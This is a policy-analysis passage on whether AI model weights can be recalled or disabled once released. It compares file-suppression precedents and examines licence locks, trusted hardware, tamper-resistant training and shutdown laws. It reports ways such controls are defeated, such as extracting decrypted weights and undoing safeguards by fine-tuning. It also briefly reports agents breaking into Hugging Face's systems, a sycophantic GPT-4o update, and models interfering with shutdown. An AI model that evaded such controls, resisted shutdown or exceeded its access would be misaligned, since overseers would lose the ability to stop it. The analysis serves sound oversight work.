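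Facebook blocked copies of the 2019 Christchurch shooting video by hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so platforms check videos with perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses the picture. People still got past the filter by filming their screens or editing the footage, and Facebook added more than 800 visibly different versions to a database that it shared with other companies. New Zealand also made it a crime to possess or share the video, and a court sentenced one man to 21 months in prison for distributing it. Copies survive on sites that don't cooperate, but the video became rare on the large platforms, which protected people who might otherwise have seen it by accident. Hardly anyone defended a right to share it, whereas many programmers thought DeCSS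 and the AACS key should be public.

Authorities came closest to a successful remote deletion with Emotet, malware that a criminal gang used to break into computers and sell access to other gangs. The US Justice Department estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million machines between April 2020 and January 2021. Infected machines regularly contacted the gang's servers for instructions and updates. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of those servers, and German police used them to send an update that cut the machines' link to the gang and, on April 25, uninstalled Emotet.

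The operation did not need the cooperation of the owners, most of whom did not know they had Emotet and would have wanted it removed. The police also did not need a complete list of infected machines in advance, because the machines connected to servers the police controlled. But they could not remove malware that other gangs had installed through Emotet, or delete the source code from its authors' computers. In November 2021 security researchers saw another criminal network, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet. By this measure, the operation made Emotet rare for about ten months.

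Tornado Cash is a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency deposits so that it is hard to trace who withdrew what. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts, so they could no longer switch them off. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022, citing its use by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and this made it illegal for Americans to use. The main website went offline, and GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts.

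The contracts kept running on thousands of computers, but far fewer people used them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that deposits fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the sanctions. Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later found that the effect on use was immediate and lasting, though some users carried on. The decline also made the service less useful to those who remained, because a mixer hides each person's money among other people's. In March 2024 Elliptic, another tracing company, reported that Lazarus, the intended target of the sanctions, had gone back to Tornado Cash after the authorities closed the mixer it had moved to.

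In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, which were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. However, a Dutch court had already sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and in August 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

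### Which aims were met, and by what means

| Target | Existence ended | Made rare | Made inconvenient | What had most effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | No | No | Somewhat, in products sold abroad | Export rules for companies |
| DeCSS | No | No | Slightly | Court orders against sellers and publishers |
| AACS key | No | No | Yes, for new discs and briefly | Replacing the key |
| Gun files | No | No | Slightly | Order to the original publisher |
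| Pirated films | No | No | Yes, when many sites went at once | Blocks by internet providers, server seizures |
| Christchurch video | No | Yes, on large platforms | Yes | Hash matching at upload |
| Emotet | No | Yes, for about ten months | Yes, while its servers were down | Update through captured servers |
| Tornado Cash | No | No | Yes | Legal risk for users and intermediaries |

The "No" for existence in every row is unsurprising, since no one had a list of all the copies. The cases differed in how much people's use of the file depended on something an authority could control. Almost everyone who might have seen the Christchurch video by accident would have seen it on a few platforms, and every working Emotet infection depended on the gang's servers. Users of Tornado Cash could send transactions without the website, but many of them needed exchanges and other businesses that would not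 risk handling the money. Someone with a copy of DeCSS needed only a computer and a DVD to use it.

The State Department acted within three days of the Liberator's release, and Facebook removed the original Christchurch video within about an hour of the broadcast, but even these quick responses came after someone had made a copy. Facebook could keep checking new uploads automatically, millions of times if necessary, whereas the film industry's lawyers had to find each page and write to its operator.

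### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Several things make AI models easier to suppress than these files. Weights are much larger, and a terabyte of numbers could not be printed on a T-shirt or uploaded to many free hosting services. A large model also needs expensive hardware, much as a printed gun needs a printer, so authorities have something to control besides the file. Models also go out of date. Few people today would go to much trouble to get a language model from 2023, so a model's file can become rare once better models are available.

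File size makes suppression easier mainly for the largest models. The quantized 27-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up about 14 gigabytes, less than many Blu-ray films. Princeton CITP's post on the AACS letters argued that an industry that could not stop people from sharing enormous film files had no hope of stopping a 16-byte key. People shared those films over the much slower home connections of 2007.

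After the industry replaced the AACS key, the old key could not open new discs, but an old AI model can still do everything it did on the day of its release. It becomes less dangerous only if the world changes around it, for example if software makers fix the flaws that it can find. Such adaptation may be one of the more useful lessons of the AACS case, because it makes copies less valuable without anyone having to delete them. But it doesn't work against every danger, and people who use old software would remain exposed.

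Hash matching could make a banned model rare on the main hubs if they checked each upload against a list of prohibited files. An exact hash would miss every derivative model, but the equivalent of a perceptual hash may be possible for weights. *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023) describes a fingerprint that still identifies the original model after further training. Someone could evade this check by altering the weights more thoroughly or encrypting the file before uploading it. The check would also not affect torrents or private servers, where most copies of LLaMA were beyond Meta's reach after the leak.

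Emotet's removal is a poor guide to AI models in general. It worked because the malware kept contacting a server for instructions and ran what it received. An app that updates its own model might do the same, but a model file downloaded separately does not. Tornado Cash is a closer comparison for an open-weight model offered by cloud companies, since pressure on those companies could drive away many customers while leaving the model file intact. A person running the model at home would not need the companies at all.

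The most important difference is how much harm the remaining copies can do. A film studio loses money roughly in proportion to the number of people who pirate its films, so it benefits from making piracy inconvenient enough to deter a fifth of them. Some harms from AI are similar, since there will probably be fewer victims if fewer people can easily make fake sexual images or fraudulent messages. But a single group could use a model to help cause a catastrophe, even if almost everyone else had been deterred.

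Suppose that 10,000 people have a dangerous model, and each has an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^10,000. If suppression removes nine-tenths of the users at random, the exponent falls to 1,000. With *q* at one in 100,000, the overall risk falls from about 9.5 percent to 1 percent, nearly in proportion to the number of users. With *q* at one in 1,000, it falls only from more than 99.99 percent to 63 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same reduction in use could be enough for one model and far too little for another.

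The assumption that suppression removes users at random is also too favorable. The British blocks deterred people who did not care enough to look for a way around them, and Lazarus returned to Tornado Cash while many lawful users stayed away. If the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most determined to keep it, the risk will fall proportionally less than the number of users. However, some would-be attackers lack the patience or technical knowledge to find a banned model and make it work, so a little inconvenience might stop them.

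## Technical locks, licences and legal orders for released models

A safeguard limits what a copy of a model does, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests, while a revocation mechanism stops the copy from running. The developer of a hosted model has both. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. The paper covers five groups of technical measures for open-weight models, from filtering the training data to tracing models after release, and none of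 them would stop a copy from running.

### Weights tied to a machine or a license server

A lock on the weights comes closer to revocation. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford and colleagues looked for ways to protect companies whose models might leak. One method alters the weights so that the model works badly after quantization, which makes it harder to run on cheaper machines. Another makes the model depend on features of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. In their tests, the locks added little work or delay and made the models much less usable on unauthorized hardware.

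The researchers aimed only to make unauthorized use inconvenient, and they accepted that major changes to the model could get around a lock. A hardware lock also lets anyone with the right chip run the model indefinitely, so it would help a coordinated halt only if the authorities controlled every chip of that kind.

A licence check would let the developer withdraw access to a model after release. The developer encrypts the weights before releasing them. When a user starts the program, it contacts the developer's server, which confirms that the licence is valid and sends back a key. The program then decrypts the weights, loads them into memory and runs the model. To withdraw access, the developer stops issuing keys, and each copy stops working the next time it needs one.

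Encrypted weights are decrypted on the holder's own machine, because the processor needs them in usable form to calculate anything. A person who controls the machine can save them at that point, or alter the program so that it no longer checks for permission. The hobbyists who extracted the AACS keys exploited the same weakness in disc-playing software. Better designs take more skill to break, but a single success produces an ordinary file that anyone can run without a check. As with a recall, the lock is likely to fail at least once among thousands of holders, even if each failure is rare.

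Older evidence comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), in which Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular mobile apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41 percent did nothing to protect them. The researchers used fairly simple methods to extract models from 66 percent of the apps that had encryption or other protection. App makers had less to lose than a frontier developer and probably tried less hard, so a better scheme might hold up longer. But many more people would try to break the protection on a frontier model.

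### What trusted hardware would change

Trusted hardware would move the check to a place the owner cannot easily alter. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read and has an area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot inspect. It sends the developer's server a signed statement of what hardware and software it is using, a step called remote attestation. If the server accepts the statement, it releases the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, so the owner sees only the outputs. The developer can then revoke the model by refusing to renew the key. Nvidia's H100 and later data center chips already have an optional mode that protects data in this way.

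An owner with physical access to the machine can still attack it. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. They showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. Intel and AMD do not promise that these products will withstand physical attacks. A cloud customer who trusts the data center's staff may accept that, but a developer trying to lock out the machine's owner needs protection against physical attacks.

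Other researchers propose licensing the chip itself. Perez cites designs in which a processor stops working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorizes it. Withholding authorization would work even on a model whose weights had been public for years, since the authority would not need to know which file the chip was running. It would also stop ordinary work on the same chip, and Perez notes that the result would depend on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

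Neither design helps much with chips that people already own. A manufacturer could add a licensing requirement through a software update only if the chip's design allowed it and the owner installed the update. The protected mode is optional, and the same chip will run unencrypted weights outside it. Trusted hardware could therefore make some future models revocable, but only if their developers never published an unencrypted copy and nobody extracted one.

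### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Other methods are meant to limit what copies can do, rather than stop them from running. Developers sometimes release a model with a separate program that filters requests and replies, but users can turn that program off, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the model's weights.

Ordinary safety training changes a model's weights, but a little further training can undo it. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. In TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker training the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. In the team's tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. But an attacker can use a method the developer did not simulate. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight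 LLMs*, published later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack could defeat TAR and a similar defense.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, written after several powerful releases in the summer of 2025, reports that someone can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. That could still deter a casual user, but once a skilled person publishes an altered copy, anyone can use it without the safeguards.

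Filtering the training data has produced better results. If a model never reads about, say, biological weapons, an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to recover and must teach it the subject from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological threats. When they then trained the filtered models on such text, the models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This resistance was more than ten times that of models with defenses added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the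 model, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the request, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards. Casper and colleagues cite another test in which filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

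The Institute's researchers rank data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which outsiders have full access to the model. They describe their ratings as best guesses, but ranking filtering this high seems reasonable, because every copy of the model lacks the filtered knowledge and restoring it takes real effort. Filtering suits a new model whose main danger is knowledge of one field. It cannot change models already in circulation, and it would contribute little to a halt on AI systems with broad general abilities.

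### Orders addressed to the developer

A developer or government that cannot disable a copy can still try to make its use unlawful. Revoking a license withdraws permission to use the file, although the file keeps working. Developers often cannot revoke the license, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss and many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 license, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to anyone who follows its terms. Meta's Llama licenses let the company end the agreement with a user who breaks the rules, and the user must then delete the model. Meta would first have to learn of the breach, and it might have to go to court if the user refused to delete the model.

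California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, requires a provider to revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The licensee must then stop using the system, and state or local lawyers can ask a court to enforce this. The law therefore reaches copies outside the developer's control, but only when a known licensee has disabled the labeling.

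The EU's AI Act contains the only binding power in Perez's survey that applies directly to general-purpose models. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Perez explains that the request is binding because a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

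The provider of a hosted model could comply with a recall request by switching the model off. The provider of an open-weight model could delete its own pages, ask hubs to delete mirrors and tell known users to stop. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure *aiming* to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same definition applies to models, a provider that made every reasonable effort would probably have complied even if thousands of copies kept running, and the request would place no duty on the people who had those copies. Someone who alters a model heavily enough can become the provider of the new version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the alteration must use at least a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few derivative models come close to that threshold.

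SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative model under their control. The requirement would not have applied to copies held by others. Without that limit, the bill would in effect have banned open-weight releases of the models it covered, because no developer could have published weights and still complied. SB 1047 would also have required some operators of large computing clusters to maintain a shutdown capability. That provision might have applied to a customer's copy of an open-weight model, whoever had developed it.

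The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The department could order them to take these steps after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a model's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

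The bill covers a company only if it operates the model, or a system that incorporates it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A laboratory that published weights but offered no service would not be covered. A large cloud company selling access to another developer's open-weight model might be, so the bill could stop some copies that the developer does not control. The bill would not apply to a firm that ran a downloaded model only for its own staff, and it exempts anyone who operates or offers a model solely for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

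A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and, as far as practicable, notify the model's operators and users, who would have no duty to shut down their own copies. Every year, the department would have to update its definitions of the companies and systems covered, taking into account how developers make weights available. It might therefore later include some open-weight developers, but it could not give them a technical means of shutting down other people's computers.

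Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu has presented it mainly as a response to hosted models. In an August interview, posted by his office as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he cited unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a structured test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside such tests. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January,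 because otherwise supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Laws that can bind the holder of a copy

The broadest wording in Perez's survey is in South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can ask anyone who develops or uses the technology for an emergency shutdown when it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. On its face, this could apply to a company running a model it had downloaded. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated institution exists to exercise it. The agency would also have to know who was running the model.

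The EU's AI Act regulates some users through its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. An organization must suspend its use of such a system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. The rule applies to both rented and downloaded models, but it exempts personal, nonprofessional use and so doesn't cover most people who run a model on a laptop.

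Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, allows state agencies to require that a system be suspended or recalled in response to a serious incident. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend an AI service if the company refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Such an order could stop the company from offering an open-weight model to the public, but it applies only to the service, so private copies would keep working. Perez's survey found no instrument in force that provides for a halt at the level of servers, chips or the power supply, and none of the binding stopping provisions it covers is addressed to model hubs.

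### The case for banning a model anyway

Governments could regulate hubs and cloud companies, which might have a large effect even if many copies survived. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for this approach. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review open-weight models for safety, as it does hosted ones, and to ban only those that fail. The Trump administration's voluntary review program apparently leaves out open-weight models.

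The usual objection to a US ban, which MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that it would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that US law can reach hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He says a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would have little wish to use it. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

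Bad actors could get the file by torrent, and some models run on a home computer, so MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that they would *have* to use such a hub or cloud. But he is probably right about most businesses. A bank or software company has auditors, customers and a legal department, and would have little reason to keep a prohibited model when lawful ones were available. The UK AI Security Institute argues more cautiously that it expects halting downloads to slow a released model's spread. It suggests that developers offer a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner.

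A ban would accomplish much more before release than after it. If a model fails its review while the developer still has the only copies, the authorities can prevent the weights from spreading. Once the weights are public, a ban removes the model mainly from people willing to obey it. The Institute also recommends staged deployment, in which a developer first gives people limited access and watches how they use the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

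MacCarthy regards offshore facilities and foreign companies as the real enforcement problem, and he proposes cooperation with other governments, especially China's. He also suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market. This would give foreign developers that sell services to American firms a strong reason to submit their models for review, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States would have much less to lose.

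## The hardware needed to run a released model

Someone who keeps a banned model still needs a machine that can run it. That machine can be far smaller than the one that trained the model, mainly because training involves much more text. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, and it repeats this for trillions of tokens, whereas a reply might be a thousand tokens long.

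Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth illustrates the difference in computing between training a model and running it. It uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Training on that many tokens takes at least 5 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the job would take one chip more than 4,000 years, or 16,000 chips about three months. Generating a 1,000-token reply would take one chip about 1.5 seconds of computation, if the chip had enough memory to hold the model.

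Training also takes more memory per parameter than running a model. The computer has to store the weights, the latest corrections to them, and running averages of earlier corrections. Together these often take around 16 bytes per parameter, while a compressed model can run with half a byte per parameter.

### Memory and speed

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the machine's fast memory:

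*Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory*

The working memory grows with the length of the conversation because it holds intermediate results for every token. For Qwen3-32B, a model Alibaba released in 2025, it takes about 0.26 megabytes per token (two sets of 1,024 values in each of 64 layers, at 2 bytes per value). A conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, therefore needs 8.4 gigabytes of working memory, in addition to about 16 gigabytes for the weights stored at 4 bits each.

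The model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. When a chip serves a single user, it usually finishes the arithmetic before the next weights arrive. The speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second:

*Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

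Real speeds are lower because the chip also has to read the working memory and loses some time between steps. One common technique can exceed the limit. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them all in a single reading of its weights.

Quantization saves memory and also raises a model's maximum speed, as much as fourfold when the weights go from 16 bits to 4, but it reduces accuracy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each halving of the number of bits. On a test of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5 percent at 16 bits and 49.0 at 4 bits. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5 at 16 bits, although its weights took up slightly more memory than those of the 4-bit Qwen3-14B. People with little memory therefore usually do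 better with a large, heavily quantized model than with a small, precise one.

A mixture-of-experts model must be stored in full, but it saves time by reading only some of its weights for each token. Most of its weights are divided into many groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of these per token. A dense model uses all its weights every time. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares two Qwen models, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the first takes up about 199 gigabytes but reads only 8.5 gigabytes per token, while the second takes up 13.5 gigabytes and reads all of them. The larger model therefore has a higher maximum speed on a machine that can hold it, but most home computers cannot.

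### Three examples

Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model that Willison ran on his laptop, needs 13.5 gigabytes of memory for its weights at 4 bits each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that sold for about $2,000 at its launch in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes a second. The weights take up less than half of that memory, and the bandwidth limits the model to about 133 tokens a second, which is far faster than people read. A 16-gigabyte card could also hold the model, but would leave room only for short conversations.

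Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested such cards on tasks a small company might run. The RTX 5090 produced text 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast as the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti. The speed formula predicts a ratio of about four, since the cheaper card has a quarter of the bandwidth. Nvidia's 4-bit format was 1.6 times as fast as 16 bits, with a quality loss of 2 to 4 percent. The theoretical gain is fourfold, but the tests fell well short of it, perhaps because they served several users at once, when arithmetic takes up more of the time. Knoop and Holtmann concluded that consumer cards could reliably replace cloud services for most of this work, except where people needed fast answers about long documents.

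Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up somewhat more than 500 gigabytes, because some parts stay at higher precision. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model on a server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory. The chips' combined memory bandwidth would in theory allow more than 1,600 tokens a second for a single user, but the real speed is far lower because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

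Six linked desktops with 128 gigabytes of memory each could also hold Kimi K2.5. The simplest arrangement gives each machine a sixth of the layers and passes every token through all six in turn. This adds memory but no speed for a single user, because only one machine works at a time. If each has an Apple M4 Max chip, with a memory bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second, they could generate at most about 34 tokens a second, ignoring network delay. That would be comfortable for conversation but slow for an agent that has to write and test thousands of lines of code.

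Some single workstations can also hold models of nearly this size. Osman, whose company helps people run AI on their own hardware, reports that GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, runs on an Nvidia DGX Station that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. He gives no speeds and has a commercial interest in such setups. But his claim is consistent with the memory formula, since the model needs about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and each machine has about twice that.

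Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, a 2024 phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, the model took an average of 37 seconds to answer a question, compared with 3.5 seconds on an M4 Max desktop. The phone was about ten times slower, close to the ninefold difference in memory bandwidth. The model also got fewer answers right on the phone, 38.0 percent compared with 44.5 percent on the desktop. The researchers also report a 16-bit run on the phone, which is puzzling because the weights alone would have filled its memory. Newer phones have more memory, but still much less than a good graphics card.

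| Model and machine | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Bandwidth per second | Speed ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, RTX 5090 | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 1,800 GB | 133 tokens/s |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active, eight H100s | 500 GB | 16 GB | 26,800 GB | 1,675 tokens/s |
| The same model, six M4 Max desktops | 500 GB | 16 GB | 546 GB, one machine at a time | 34 tokens/s |
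| 4 billion, iPhone 16 Pro | 2 GB | 2 GB | 60 GB | 30 tokens/s |

### What small machines do badly

Saad-Falcon and colleagues put about a million questions to open-weight models that can run on a desktop or laptop. They found that the models could answer 88.7 percent of the questions if the user always picked the best model for each one. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.4 percent. Each question needed only a single answer, and the models still failed almost all of the hardest reasoning problems.

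Long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, are harder for a small model. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, that falls to 22 percent. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the drop is usually less severe. *SWE-MeM* (2026) describes two models trained with the same method for managing their memory during long programming jobs. The 30-billion-parameter model fixed 60.2 percent of the software problems in a standard test, and the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 43.4 percent.

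The same agent also runs more slowly on a small machine. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave 80 command-line tasks to MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on an M4 Max desktop and on a server with eight H100s. It completed 37.5 percent of the tasks on the desktop and 39.7 percent on the server, a difference well within the margin of error, but the desktop took about eleven times as long. The test was small, but the slowdown was about the same on another 165 tasks. Someone with a desktop could therefore do much the same work if it wasn't urgent.

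Running many copies at once is a greater weakness of home hardware. A data center chip can answer dozens of users together by reading each weight once and using it for all their requests. On an Nvidia B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that answering 64 requests together used between a twelfth and a twentieth of the energy per answer that answering them one at a time did, depending on the model. A person at home rarely has 64 requests waiting. Someone who wanted 64 agents to search software for flaws could group their requests too, but each agent needs its own working memory. An RTX 5090 holding Qwen3-32B at 4 bits has room for just under two conversations of 32,000 tokens, or nearly four with the working memory at 8 bits. Osman claims that eight older gaming cards can run about 15 agents with a 27-billion-parameter model, but he doesn't say how long their conversations are or how fast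 they work.

Large contexts run into the same limit. For Qwen3-32B, the working memory for 128,000 tokens takes about 34 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 has. Many newer models need less, and software can also help. *KVMem* (2026) keeps an agent's entire history available but loads only a selected part into the model's active context. In tests with Qwen3.8-27B on 16 programming tasks, with four attempts at each, this could make the agent more effective and more efficient than the usual approach of repeatedly compressing the history. The test was small and run by the method's developers, but it suggests that at least some of these limits will ease without new hardware.

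### Models that Apple, Google and Microsoft control

Most phone owners who run a language model on their device have never downloaded one themselves. Apple, Google and Microsoft supply small models with their software, mainly to summarize messages, rewrite text and suggest replies.

Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters when the company described it in 2025, and it stored most of its weights at 2 bits each. By the memory formula, that takes less than a gigabyte. The model runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones, and on recent iPads and Macs, and other companies' apps can send it requests through the operating system. Google's Gemini Nano runs similarly on many Android phones, where a system service called AICore delivers and updates it. Chrome can also download a version to ordinary computers. Microsoft's Phi Silica, with 3.3 billion parameters, comes through Windows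 Update on Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with a dedicated AI processor.

If ordered to, the three companies could disable these models on hundreds of millions of devices through a remote update. Chrome already deletes Gemini Nano automatically when disk space runs low. An update would miss devices that stayed offline or had updates turned off, and a skilled user might copy the model file elsewhere before the update arrived. The recall would still be fairly effective, but it would remove some of the least capable models in use.

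Such updates do not reach downloaded copies of Qwen or Kimi, or of Gemma and Phi, whose weights Google and Microsoft publish themselves. Vendors do have some influence over the software that runs downloaded models. Apple could remove apps that run them from its App Store, and Microsoft could use Windows' built-in virus scanner to block known programs or model files. These measures would work better on iPhones, where most people can install apps only through channels Apple controls, than on PCs, whose owners can turn off the scanner or switch to Linux.

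### How many machines there are

The number of graphics cards is the easiest to estimate because analysts count shipments. Makers shipped 12.5 million cards for PCs in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), up from 8.1 million in the third quarter of 2024 (Jon Peddie Research, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024). These rates correspond to between 32 and 50 million cards a year. If the average card stays in use for four years, between 130 and 200 million are in use, not counting the graphics chips built into laptops.

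Peddie's firm forecasts 193 million cards in use by 2030. Less than two years earlier it had forecast 119 million by 2028, so even specialists are unsure of the total. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of a conference speech, chief executive Jensen Huang refers to "hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems" that run the company's software, but this includes laptops and data center machines.

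Many of these cards have too little memory for the models in the examples. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reports that in the July 2026 survey of users of the gaming service Steam, 25.9 percent had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and 25.3 percent had 8. If the first share applied to 150 million cards, about 39 million would have 16 gigabytes, and a smaller number would have more than that. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* cautions that the survey does not represent all PC gamers. The survey probably represents office computers even less well, so 39 million may be too high.

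There seems to be no public count of high-memory desktops. Apple sells more than 20 million Macs a year, and if one in fifty had at least 64 gigabytes of memory, that would add 400,000 a year. Allowing for other makers, the total is probably in the low millions. The total may soon grow faster, because Nvidia (2026) announced laptops and compact desktops for the fall of 2026 that it says can run models with 120 billion parameters. For phones, a rough estimate is 900 million, assuming that 1.2 billion smartphones are sold each year and that a quarter of those sold from 2024 to 2026 have at least 8 gigabytes of memory and a recent processor. Assuming a different share could easily change the estimate by several hundred million.

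*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates the computing power of 100 high-end gaming cards with that of 33 H100s. Most people own much weaker cards. The most common card in the Steam survey, Nvidia's RTX 3060 from 2021, has about a twentieth of an H100's computing power. To convert graphics cards to H100-equivalents, the table assumes that they average a tenth of an H100 overall and slightly more for those with 16 gigabytes of memory.

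| Cards counted | Number | H100-equivalents per card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cards, if every one were high-end | 150 million | 0.33 | 50 million |
| All cards, at an assumed average | 150 million | 0.10 | 15 million |
| Cards with 16 gigabytes | 39 million | 0.15 | 6 million |

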